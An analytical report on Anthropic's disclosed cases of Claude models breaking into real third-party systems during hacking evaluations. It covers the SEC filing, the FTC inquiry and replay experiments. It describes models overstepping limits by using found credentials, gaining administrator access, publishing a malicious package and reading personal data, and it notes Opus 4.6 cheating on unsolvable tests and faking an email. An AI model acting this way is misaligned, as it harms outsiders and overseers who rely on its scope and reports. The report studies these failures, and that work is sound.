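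Anthropic hasn't said whether similar redaction rights apply to the incident investigation. If they do, METR may be able to publish its conclusions about the January case but not all of the supporting evidence. Some redactions are likely anyway, to protect the owner of the machine.

### What Anthropic told investors

Before an IPO, most American companies file a form called an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. In *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, the journalist Luke Barnes (2026) describes the usual S-1 as partly a box-checking exercise and partly a sales pitch. Anthropic's was about 400 pages long.

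Much of an S-1 consists of the prospectus, the document that investors receive. In Anthropic's prospectus, the section on risk factors begins on page 26. CBS News puts its length at 93 pages in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Radar Digital published the fullest account of the filing's passage on the break-ins, but it paraphrases the passage without giving its page or section. The passage is most likely in the risk factors. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic told investors that four of its models had got into outside systems during pre-release tests. As in September, Anthropic attributed this to a configuration error and gave the same range for the length of the sessions.

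Anthropic then described one episode in more detail, in which a preliminary version of a model used a stored password to gain administrator access to a third party's system. The passage also covers further credentials, changed settings and one individual's personal data.

Anthropic also told investors that it had notified those involved and had found no evidence that the models deliberately tried to escape human oversight or coordinate with each other. It said it had suspended some hacking tests and paused its use of reinforcement learning environments it considered riskier.

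Radar Digital does not name the model or date the episode, so the match with the January case is inferred from the details. The actions and their order are the same as in Anthropic's September account, and the "preliminary version" fits an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6. None of the other three incidents fits. Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared a name with its fictional target, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and the research model got in through an exposed debugging page and a database attack.

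### What the investors' version leaves out

Unlike the September post, Radar Digital's summary does not mention that the model had cut off its own target by accident, that the quit command failed, or that the model tried to give up eight times. It also omits that Anthropic's first review missed the case and that the break-in was more than six months old when Anthropic found it. The article takes only about two minutes to read, so the filing itself may include some of these facts.

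If Anthropic did leave them out, an investor would get a worse impression of the model than the September account gives, because its attempts to stop are the main point in its favour. The investor would also get a better impression of Anthropic, because the broken command was in Anthropic's software and the company's incomplete search partly caused the long delay.

Radar Digital writes in its summary that the environment stayed online "despite instructions to block that access", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier accounts. Anthropic's posts mention no such instruction. If Anthropic had told Irregular to block the connection, more of the blame would fall on Irregular. However, the English article appears to be a translation from Portuguese, so the phrase may be a loose description of the prompt's line about internet access.

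Anthropic has amended the filing at least twice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the first amendment, on 2 November, added third-quarter results and a warning that Anthropic might soon meet its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress. The second, on 10 November, set an estimated price of $70 to $78 a share, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). Neither article mentions a change to the passage on the break-ins, but neither compares its wording across the versions.

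### Why a list of risks includes past events

A risk factor is a warning about what might go wrong, but it can also describe something that already has, because a warning can mislead people if it presents a past event as only a possibility.

Suppose thieves emptied one of Harbour Lane Freight's warehouses in March. The company knows this, but when it sells shares, it warns investors only that thieves could break into its warehouses. The warning is true, since thieves could break in again, but an investor would naturally assume that no break-in had happened yet and might pay too much for the shares.

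Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a registration statement that misstates an important fact or leaves out one needed to keep the rest from being misleading. Courts have applied similar reasoning to the regular reports of public companies. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed part of a shareholder lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, to go ahead. The shareholders argued that Alphabet had described security failures as something that could happen when it already knew about a flaw that had exposed users' data on its social network, Google+.

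The law requires a company to disclose a past incident only if it is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Anthropic may not have thought the January break-in important enough by itself to disclose. But if it warned investors that its models might act harmfully during tests, omitting four cases in which they had done so would have been legally risky.

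The SEC does not vouch for the filing's account of the January case. The cover page carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on the accuracy or adequacy of the prospectus. The account is still Anthropic's own, based on the same investigation as the September post, though Anthropic now faces legal liability to investors if it is misleading.

### The filing was not the first disclosure

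Anthropic publicly disclosed all four break-ins, the January case last, at least 47 days before its public IPO filing. The Next Web covered the January case in September. Some coverage of the filing still gave the impression that Anthropic had kept the break-ins secret until then. For example, the description of Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) says that the filing revealed the failures involving four models.

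According to Radar Digital, the filing disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft.

Anthropic had also submitted a confidential version of its registration statement in June. That version can't have described the January break-in, because Anthropic did not yet know about any of the four incidents. If the company had gone public a few months sooner, investors would have bought shares without this information, though Anthropic would not have been hiding anything it knew.

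### How people reacted to the filing

Most coverage focused on much larger risks than a break-in during a test. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlighted Anthropic's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (Associated Press, 2026) highlighted the risk that models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. An expert told CBS News that this was "not an ordinary technology risk". These reactions are about the dangers of AI in general and add little to what we know about the January case.

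Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought that Anthropic had played down the danger to sound like a normal company (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). In his view, the company treated problems with its models' alignment mostly as mundane.

Radar Digital's summary gives this criticism some support. It reports that a configuration error explains the four break-ins and that the models weren't trying to escape oversight. In September, Anthropic had gone further, saying that the models' behaviour was itself misaligned and, among other problems, reckless. An investor who learned only about the configuration error might think that fixing the test environments had solved the problem. Whether the criticism is fair depends on the rest of the filing. The risk factors probably contain more on the subject than the summary does, since Mowshowitz's review has a section titled "Claude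 Seems Pretty Misaligned to Anthropic".

The State of AI, a small news site, saw the legal setting as the most important part of the story. It argued that warning about AI had done Anthropic little harm in the past and had even helped its brand, whereas a company is liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus. That liability is a good reason to take the filing seriously, but it also encourages companies to list every risk their lawyers can think of. Readers will learn much more about the January break-in from the September post, which Anthropic published without the same legal pressure.

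### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is also looking into safety incidents at AI companies. It began an inquiry in the summer and has demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The documents reportedly concern safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

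It is unclear whether the FTC is examining the January case. Anthropic published the case in September, so the FTC may not have known about it when writing its first requests. A general request for documents on safety incidents could still cover the case.

The FTC is using its power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. The January break-in doesn't fit easily into a consumer protection case, because the model was not a released product and Anthropic has not suggested that the machine's owner was a customer. The break-in might be more useful to the agency as evidence about whether Anthropic's public statements on safety were accurate.

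## Did the model know that it had entered a stranger's system?

The model probably did not know, if knowing means having a settled view that the machine belonged to an outsider. But it had considered that some of the machines it was finding might be unrelated to its exercise, and Anthropic has published no sign that the model tried to find out. A more definite answer is difficult because nearly all the evidence is the model's own words, either in the reasoning it wrote during the session or in answers researchers got months later by questioning a restarted copy.

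### What the model wrote

Anthropic classified the reasoning passages that the model wrote before acting. In 87% of them, the model treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise, and in 1% it raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party. Anthropic doesn't describe the remaining 12% or so, in which the model presumably took no position. The model never described its environment as simulated and never asked whether it was authorised to attack.

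These percentages may not cover the whole session. The 1% consists of three passages, all close together, so the total was between 200 and 600 passages, allowing for rounding. But the session had at least 1,576 actions. Anthropic may have counted only the passages from the model's time on outside systems, or the model may have written nothing before many of its actions.

The model never called its surroundings simulated, although the prompt had described them that way. It may still have thought they were part of the exercise, because a machine can be part of an exercise without being simulated. The organisers of the Harbour Lane test could, for example, rent a real server from a cloud provider, fill it with an invented company's files and invite players to attack it. The server would be reachable over the internet, and breaking into it would hurt nobody. A player who thought they had found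 a server like this wouldn't be troubled by signs that it was real unless they also learned that it belonged to someone else.

The two published doubts, at actions 904 and 911, come close to this question. In the first, the model thought that some machines were likely not part of its challenge. In the second, it was already considering a login, with a password hash it had captured, to a server that it suspected was not its target. (A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and some Windows services accept it in place of the password itself.)

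Anthropic describes the model as concerned that these systems might be unrelated. That concern could also have been about wasted effort, since an unrelated machine wouldn't hold the flag. The passage at action 911 reads more that way, because someone worried about the server's owner would be unlikely to plan a login at the same time.

It is also unclear whether the doubts concerned the machine that the model broke into. If the model stayed out of the machines from action 904, the doubt did some good, but it is unclear why the model had no such doubt about the machine it entered. Anthropic has not published the third passage, which might help clarify this.

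All these figures have two limits. Written reasoning is incomplete, so a thought's absence from it is weak evidence that the thought played no part. Anthropic also relied heavily on language models to classify the reasoning and could not check all their decisions by hand. It trusts the classifications most when comparing two versions of an experiment and advises more caution with a single rate, which is the only kind of figure it has for January. The results can depend heavily on the classifier's judgement. For example, Anthropic says the model wondered at action 1,576 whether the challenge took place on a "simulator network", yet Anthropic counts no passage as describing the environment as simulated.

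### What the model answered

To question the model, researchers cut the transcript off partway through, added a message from a human and let the model reply. When they asked what machines it was dealing with, the model said 79% of the time that someone had built them for the exercise. The other 21% of the time, it said they were real systems whose owners had arranged with the organisers to take part. It never said that they most likely belonged to unrelated outsiders. When they asked whether it was authorised to access and test the systems, it always said yes, on the grounds that it was taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise.

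A restarted copy of the model gave these answers as though it were still in the middle of the session. SecurityWeek described them as given "when asked afterward", which might suggest a debriefing. The delay matters less than it would with a person trying to remember what happened in January, because a language model works from the text in front of it, and the copy had the same text as the original model had at that point.

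The timing of the questions matters more. When researchers questioned Claude Mythos 5 at points throughout its own transcript, the share of answers acknowledging real-world effects peaked at about 88% shortly after it chose its plan of attack, and later fell to nearly zero. Anthropic hasn't said where in the January transcript it asked its questions. A denial at action 912 that the machines might be a stranger's would be much more informative than the same denial at action 1,500.

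Answers also change with the wording of the question and the supposed audience. Anthropic found that "What's going on?" often produced a different reply from "Are you connected to the real internet?" Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read.

Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, said in 75% of answers that it was authorised to do so and in the rest that it was unsure. In the exchange that Anthropic published, it put the chance that it was authorised at 95%, reasoning that being in a CTF with a set target was itself the authorisation. When researchers then asked who exactly had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that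 it did not have permission.

The January model gave much the same reason, and Anthropic reports no second question to it. Its consistent yeses may therefore have been an assumption that it would have dropped under even mild questioning. The second question to Opus 4.7 was leading, though, because it also asked what the model should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant of permission, which largely supplied the answer. The concession shows that Opus 4.7 could work out that it lacked permission, but not that it had known this during the attack.

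### The claim that Anthropic withdrew

In a July post, Anthropic wrote that the models in the first three incidents had been led to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they encountered were simulations. This was one of its reasons for treating the break-ins as mainly operational failures. Even then, the claim described Opus 4.7 poorly, because the same post reported that the model had recognised its target as real.

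Anthropic withdrew the claim in September. It said it should not have made such strong statements about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and that its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

Several experiments had changed Anthropic's view. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from that model's session separately, without the surrounding text, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly said it was seeing a real system after only 1% of its actions. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31% during the period when it was debating whether the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that both models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because the copies lacked the preceding context, including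 the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access, which gave the original models a reason to distrust what they saw.

Mythos 5 also contradicted itself. When it admitted some chance of real harm and researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it answered in 56% of cases that its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or cut back its actions in only 7% of cases.

The July claim didn't cover the January case, which nobody had found yet. Anthropic's evidence about the January model is mostly the same kind that the claim rested on, written reasoning, with some answers to questions added. Anthropic therefore reports what the model said, writing that it "stated that it believed" the third party was part of the exercise.

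It isn't obvious what it means for a model to believe something, and Anthropic says that its own researchers sometimes disagreed about this. A model's belief could be the answer it gives when asked, or whatever best predicts what it will do. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) that the two can differ. They studied AISI's July incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project.

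The researchers took a summary of the model's work and added statements that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They either asked the model about the situation or let it carry on with simulated tools. With about four added statements, the model, when asked, said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With sixteen, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models the researchers tested frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, the models said that an attack would harm real people.

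The January model's answers therefore don't prove that its actions depended on thinking it had permission, but they do match its conduct. Anthropic did not find this model saying that an attack would be wrong and then carrying it out, though Anthropic asked fewer questions than AISI did and didn't vary the evidence.

### An honest mistake

In the early part of the break-in, the model could quite plausibly have mistakenly believed that the system was part of the exercise. According to its prompt, it was in a simulation with no internet access, and a password in a file is the kind of clue that people who design such exercises plant. This mistake would also explain why its answers were so consistent and why it never mentioned permission, since it would have had no reason to think it needed any.

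This explanation fits the later part less well. The model was using public internet addresses, which it should not have been able to reach if the prompt was right, and Anthropic reports no passage in which the model tried to resolve this contradiction. By action 904, the model had also written that certain machines were likely outside its challenge. An honest player would have needed a reason to dismiss that thought before going on. The model's remark about identical start times could be such a reason, but it came 367 actions later and may be about different machines.

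An honest mistake would not fully excuse the model either. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in tests as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says its surroundings are simulated, partly because some models say this while doing real work for users.

### A failure to check

Anthropic comes closest to this explanation. It writes that the model's omissions suggest it "was not carefully considering the harm its actions might cause".

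The model could have made some simple checks to find out who owned the machine. Public records list which organisation holds a block of internet addresses, although for a rented machine they may name only the cloud provider. Files on the machine might also have named its owner, and the model did read information about a real person there. If it still could not tell who the owner was, it could have left the machine alone. Professional security testers normally work from a written list of the systems they may attack, and a tester without one would be expected to ask.

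The model dropped its doubts, never mentioned permission and read a stranger's personal information, as you would expect if it didn't care much whose machines it was attacking. It is less clear why an indifferent model would keep describing the machines as part of the exercise. It may have done so because it needed to decide where to search. The excerpts from actions 1,271 and 1,576 both make sense as attempts to work out which machines might hold the flag, and the model could write many passages like these without thinking about an owner.

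Checking whether the system was real might not have protected its owner. The internal research model spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and reached the wrong conclusion. When Anthropic replayed that period, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

### Reasoning bent toward finishing

The model may also have favoured whatever conclusion let it continue. This would explain why it wrote at action 904 that some machines were likely not part of its challenge, but later accepted thin evidence that others were.

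The start times at action 1,271 show how thin evidence can mislead. Suppose a player at Harbour Lane thinks there is a 20% chance that a group of machines belongs to the exercise, so the odds are 1 to 4. Suppose also that test builders start all their machines together 90% of the time, while ordinary companies' machines start together 30% of the time, perhaps because of an update. Seeing identical start times should then multiply the odds by 90/30, or 3, making them 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. The player should now take the exercise more seriously as an explanation, but still think the machines are more likely to be a stranger's.

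The January model concluded that it was likely looking at a CTF environment. We can't determine from one excerpt whether this conclusion was biased. It would be reasonable if the model had started out thinking the chances were about even, but not if it still held the view it had expressed at action 904.

A count of many such inferences could show bias. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and looked for them in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though human developers who use such assistants keep these files too. Every invalid justification they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is good evidence of bias, because careless mistakes should sometimes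 favour the opposite conclusion. Anthropic has published no similar count for the January transcript, and the four excerpts it chose are too few to replace one.

The model's attempts to stop count against this explanation, since a model reasoning only about how to finish the task would probably not have tried to abandon it. The bias could still have begun after the quit command failed, when looking for the flag was the only work left. Anthropic says that biased reasoning and recklessness recurred across the four incidents at varying levels, but it gives no example of biased reasoning in its section on January.

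It seems most likely that the model made an honest mistake at first and then failed to check. This explanation accounts for most of what Anthropic has reported without assuming a bias that nobody has tested for in this model.

### What resampling could reveal

Anthropic did not run its replay experiments, which it calls resampling, on the January transcript. It had found this case much later than the others, and the model was an early version of an older model trained on a substantially different mix of tasks. The experiments on the other transcripts suggest what resampling this one might have shown.

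Researchers tested separately whether evidence that its target was real affected Opus 4.7's behavior and whether a lack of permission did. Adding a registration record that showed the business was several years old barely changed how often the model kept interacting with the real company's system (67% of restarts, against 69% without the record). Adding a banner to the system that forbade access cut the figure to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read pages or data. With the banner, it tried to change something, scan the system or get around a login in 2% of restarts.

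A prohibition therefore had a large effect on Opus 4.7, but readers could not have predicted this from its reasoning, which questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns. The January model's silence about authorisation may be equally uninformative. Researchers could test that model by putting a similar banner on the machine it entered. If the model then left, that would support an honest mistake or a failure to check. If it explained the banner away as part of the story and carried on, bias or recklessness would look more likely.

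Mythos 5 is an example of this second result. At the point where it was about to commit to its attack, evidence that the internet was real raised the share of restarts in which it said so from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, roughly as often as before. Only a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading its malicious package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of restarts.

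Another possibility, raised by the reminder experiment on Mythos 5, is that the January model's doubts faded. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of restarts when the message about scope came last, but in only 55% after one intervening turn and 40% after three. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which a model's own recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction, and it saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

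If an explicit instruction can lose more than half its effect in three turns, a passing remark in the model's reasoning might lose its effect at least as quickly. In that case, the doubts at actions 904 and 911 would have had little influence by action 1,271, whatever the model believed or wanted.

The doubts may also have disappeared from the text that the model could read. In long sessions, evaluation harnesses often replace the older part of the record with a summary, which is called compaction. Compaction can abruptly change a model's stated views. After one compaction, the share of Mythos 5's answers acknowledging real-world effects jumped from nearly zero to about 40%. Anthropic hasn't said whether its harness compacted the record in January, but the session was long enough that it probably did. If a summary written after action 911 left out the doubts, the model would have continued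 with no record of them. Researchers could test this by putting the doubts back into the summary and restarting the model from there.

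## Was it less serious than the other three break-ins?

Anthropic thinks so, and it is probably right about two of the three. The January model did less known damage than Claude Opus 4.7 and put far less effort into attacking outsiders than Claude Mythos 5. It is less clear why the January case should rank below that of the internal research model, which got into only one outside system and stopped on its own.

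### The other three incidents

Mythos 5 had to hack a fictional company. By action 30 it had found credentials inside the exercise that got it onto the real internet. It then read in a document that someone at the company would regularly install a certain package written in Python, a programming language. Most people get Python software from a public registry called PyPI, and nobody had registered the package's name there.

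Suppose Harbour Lane's setup guide tells new staff to install a package called harbour-tools, which has never existed. Anyone can register the name on PyPI and upload code under it. The next employee who follows the guide will download that code and run it.

Mythos 5 decided to try this. It needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, and it thought it needed a phone number to get one. It spent most of the session on these obstacles, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. It then found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them, a security vendor's scanner, leaked its credentials to the model, which used them to enter the vendor's live database. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. (Anthropic first gave the time as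 about 90 minutes, and corrected this on 10 September.) The session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package.

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it took about 1,800 actions against the right system without finding the flag. It searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name. It downloaded every user's email address, deleted one user's account and copied chat histories. It lost access when the company's system stopped responding. Three other runs of the test attacked the same company. The model also found accounts there with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind.

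The research model was working normally until its target shut down. It looked for alternatives online and scanned roughly 9,000 targets, as Anthropic reported in July. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and assumed the machines near its old target were other players' targets. It got into one of them using basic methods, including reading credentials from an exposed debugging page and SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where a website expects ordinary text. It downloaded files and installed a script to control the machine remotely. At action 1,238, more than 450 actions after it started breaking in, it recognised a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

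Anthropic originally wrote that this model had got into several neighbouring systems, but later corrected this to say that it had tried several and got into only one. Anthropic's timeline still shows break-ins to more than one system, probably because nobody updated it.

| Model | How the task went wrong | What it accessed | Did it doubt or stop? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | Knocked its target offline and could not quit | A third party's system, as administrator; more credentials; one person's information | Had brief doubts; tried to quit the task but kept attacking | Token budget ran out |
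| Opus 4.7 | Could not find the flag, then found a real company with a similar name | User data, credentials and chat histories | Knew the company was real; did not stop | Company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | Got online and chose a plan that needed a public upload | Fifteen systems ran its package; one vendor's database | Briefly thought the internet was real; did not stop | Session timed out |
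| Research model | Target shut down after 24 hours | One outside system and its files | Tested whether the internet was real; stopped late | Model called off its attack |

### Anthropic's ranking

Anthropic is most worried by the Mythos 5 case. In September it wrote that it was "less concerned" about the January case than about the other three. Earlier in the same post, it said only that, on a preliminary assessment, it did not consider the January case more severe than the others. That more cautious statement allows that the cases were equally severe, and it fits the evidence better.

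Anthropic considers this break-in less serious mainly because the model tried eight times to abandon the task. This does count in the model's favour, since it would have stopped before harming anyone if the quit command had worked.

However, two of the other models had less clear reasons to give up. Opus 4.7's assigned target was still running, and Anthropic thinks the plan Mythos 5 chose may even have been the intended solution. The research model did lose its target, and when Anthropic replayed its session with a working exit, it quit every time if the replay began early enough. So the January model may have tried to quit because of its situation, and another Claude model might have done the same. As far as Anthropic has reported, the January model tried to quit because it couldn't finish, not because it might hurt someone.

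The other reason is that many of the behaviours seen in January have changed considerably as Anthropic's training has developed. That affects how likely newer models are to do the same thing and is a sensible reason to spend more research time on them, but it doesn't make the January break-in any less serious. Opus 4.6 is an old model now, but Anthropic was weeks away from releasing it at the time.

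### How much harm each model did

Opus 4.7 probably did the most damage. Anthropic called the Opus 4.7 incident the most serious in its impact in July, before it had found the January case, and nothing it has since disclosed about January looks worse. Opus 4.7 counted 433 users in the real company's system, while Anthropic mentions only one person whose information the January model read.

The Mythos 5 package reached more organisations, but that number overstates the harm. Anthropic believes all fifteen systems belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. The clearest victim was the vendor whose database the model entered. The package was still dangerous because Mythos 5 could not control who installed it. An ordinary developer who ran it during that hour could also have lost their credentials.

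Administrator access is the strongest reason to take the January harm seriously. Suppose one intruder at Harbour Lane copies 400 customers' email addresses from the booking program, while another gets the administrator's password, reads one dispatcher's file and leaves. The first has harmed more people, but the second could have harmed everyone whose data was on the server. After the second break-in, the company also has to check every account and setting before it can be confident that nothing else happened.

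Some of the other facts about the January case sound less serious when compared with the other cases. All four models obtained credentials, and Opus 4.7 also read personal data. Only the research model and Opus 4.7 did anything much like the January model's change to the system's settings. The research model's remote-control script is the closer match, since it would also have made the machine easier to get back into.

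In both the January and research-model cases, the model entered an outsider's system and changed it in a way that could help an intruder later. The January model had administrator access and read someone's personal information. Anthropic reports neither for the research model, though the files that model downloaded may have contained personal information. The research model's 9,000 scans affected far more systems, but a scan usually only checks what a system is running.

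The owner of the system in the January break-in was also at risk for longer. Anthropic found the research model's break-in within about two months but took six to eight months to find the January one. The delay was Anthropic's fault and doesn't reflect on the model, but it gave any weakness the model had left in the system more time to cause trouble. On harm alone, the January break-in looks somewhat worse than the research model's.

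### What the conduct shows about each model

The amount of harm a model causes doesn't reliably predict how it will behave next time, because so much of it depends on luck. Mythos 5 happened to reach security scanners, and Opus 4.7 had a fictional target whose name was almost the same as a real company's.

Mythos 5 behaved worst. At action 82 it reasoned that uploading its package to the real PyPI would be an attack on real people's software and not okay, but then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. It kept working towards the upload for another 1,300 actions. Anthropic has not reported anything as deliberate in the January incident, when the model found a machine it could access and entered it.

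The comparison with Opus 4.7 is closer. Anthropic gave the other three models' conduct what it described as subjective ratings, from green (less concerning) to red (more concerning). Opus 4.7 got green for accepting that its target was real, and yellow for showing too little concern about real-world effects and for not checking whether it had permission. Anthropic did not rate the January model, which would probably deserve at least a yellow on the last two points because it quickly moved on from its doubts and never raised the question of permission.

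Opus 4.7 had more reason to hesitate because it knew it was handling real users' data. But it also had a better excuse for choosing its target, which shared a name with the company in its instructions. Anthropic has described no such link between the January exercise and the machine the model entered. These differences roughly cancel out, so the January model's attempts to quit count modestly in its favour.

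The research model is the only one of the four that stopped attacking an outside system on its own. It seems to have behaved much better than the January model, though it may have stopped by chance. When Anthropic replayed the session from the point where the model recognised the real company, the model backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time.

If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten turns, it would stop within 100 turns about 43% of the time. But if its decisions are closely linked, so that a model that has carried on once will nearly always carry on again, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer. It also hasn't replayed the January session, so nobody can say whether that model was less likely to stop or just happened not to.

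The research model made a serious effort to test whether its surroundings were real, though it reached the wrong answer, and it eventually stopped. Anthropic has reported no similar effort by the January model, but that model repeatedly tried to quit. Neither record is clearly better, and Anthropic's ranking is hardest to support on this point.

### How much a closer look might change

Anthropic's opinion of the other three models changed when it studied them more closely. In July it wrote that the lengths to which Mythos 5 had gone "fall short of ideal behavior". By September it was especially concerned about that model, partly because stronger evidence that the internet was real had barely changed its behavior. The research model also looked worse after replays. Anthropic had treated the model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism, but in the replays it rarely stopped.

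In July Anthropic singled out Opus 4.7 as the model that had carried on after recognising that a system was real. Later experiments were slightly more favourable, showing that it usually held back when there were clear signs that it lacked permission.

So Anthropic thought worse of two models after further work and somewhat better of one. Three cases are too few to predict how further work would change its view of the January model, but they show that a first reading can be quite wrong. Anthropic's judgement of the January case still rests on little more than a first reading and some follow-up questions. On this evidence, we can reasonably rank it as less serious than the Mythos 5 case, because the two models behaved very differently. The differences between the January case and the other two are small enough that a few replays could reverse their ranking.

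### What outsiders have said

There are few independent judgements of the January case. SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's ranking and its reasons without adding an outside assessment. Infosecurity Magazine also covered the case, but the only expert it quoted, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, was discussing OpenAI agents that had used a German wiki as a message board. *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* (Gooding, 2026), an article for the security company Socket, focused mainly on Mythos 5. METR has yet to release its findings.

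Two earlier comments cover only the July cases but apply fairly well to January. Sophos, a security company, warned that giving a model permission to attack one target does not limit where it goes. The January model is a good example, because it could not reach its target and moved to a stranger's machine. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) called the July incidents "less impressive" than OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. The January login was also less impressive than that break-in, though a victim may not care how much skill an intruder needed.

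The Next Web argued that the four cases were a problem in the "evaluation supply chain", the outside companies and systems that developers rely on for tests, rather than four independent failures by models. That explains well how the models got online, but not why they then behaved so differently, with one publishing malware and another eventually leaving its target alone, so their conduct is still worth comparing.

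Several outlets were struck most by the delay in discovering the January incident. OODA Loop's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* presented it as a sign that developers find it hard to spot unexpected behaviour. The Next Web connected it to laws on reporting serious incidents, such as the European Union's AI Act, and pointed out that the duty to report begins only when a company knows an incident has happened.

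## Has similar behaviour appeared in other Claude models?

Yes, before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, late versions of it sometimes got past obstacles in ordinary office work by using credentials that nobody had given them. Later Claude models have done similar things in tests and in real work. The newest ones usually do so less often, though one test showed the opposite.

### What Anthropic knew in February

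The system card for Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety test results, describes what Anthropic staff saw while using snapshots from late in its training. One user asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, but the model wasn't logged in. It searched an internal system, found a misplaced access token, and used it, although it knew the token belonged to someone else.

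Another time, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a token for Slack, a workplace messaging service, on the computer where it was running, and used it to question a Slack bot in a public channel, posting from its user's account. This case is milder because the model had deliberately been given broad permissions on that computer.

The GitHub case closely resembles the January break-in. Both times the model couldn't do its task in the intended way, looked around, found a credential that someone had left accessible, and used it without asking. The model did far less harm in the GitHub case, but its behaviour is harder to excuse because nobody was running a hacking exercise. It had no reason to think the token was a planted clue, and it knew the token wasn't its user's. The GitHub case is therefore some reason to doubt that the exercise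 alone explains the January login.

Staff reported other reckless shortcuts. The model once used an internal tool in an unsupported way by changing a setting whose name included "DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED". It also shut down all of a user's processes because one of them seemed to be broken. Anthropic ran an automated monitor over about 10% of the model's actions in Claude Code and found occasional further cases, including some in which the model acquired tokens more aggressively.

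Anthropic had also tested Opus 4.6 on a set of coding problems with no honest solution. The model cheated 50% of the time, and 23% of the time when the prompt asked it to report an unreasonable task instead. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, were slightly higher, at 55% and 35%.

The results were worse when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through windows and buttons. Anthropic edited these tasks so that the intended solution no longer worked, and the model often found an unapproved workaround. For example, when a task required forwarding an email that didn't exist, it sometimes made one up and sent it. Unlike earlier models, it did this kind of thing even when its instructions discouraged it. But it was slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to take the most blatant shortcuts Anthropic had planted, such as taking credentials to get past a login page.

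Outside testers also looked at early versions of the model. Apollo Research received checkpoints on 24 and 26 January. It saw no extreme misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. AISI spent three working days checking whether an early snapshot would sabotage AI safety research, and found no case of it. Neither organisation seems to have tested the model in a hacking exercise that had gone wrong.

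### How Anthropic and METR judged it

Anthropic concluded in the system card that Opus 4.6 was about as trustworthy as Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published later in February, assessed whether the model might act in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. It listed among its findings that the model had taken tokens, and rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic judged that the model's misbehaviour was "well explained by the simple goal of completing assigned tasks" and showed no sign of a hidden, dangerous aim.

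That explanation has held up well. The January model also seems to have been trying to finish its task, and what Anthropic called overeagerness in February is much the same as what it called recklessness in September. But Anthropic thought these failures were unlikely to contribute to any of the eight routes to catastrophe it considered, such as a model poisoning the training data of later models. A break-in at an outside organisation during a test was not one of the eight, so the low rating for catastrophe was little evidence of whether the same habit could harm outsiders.

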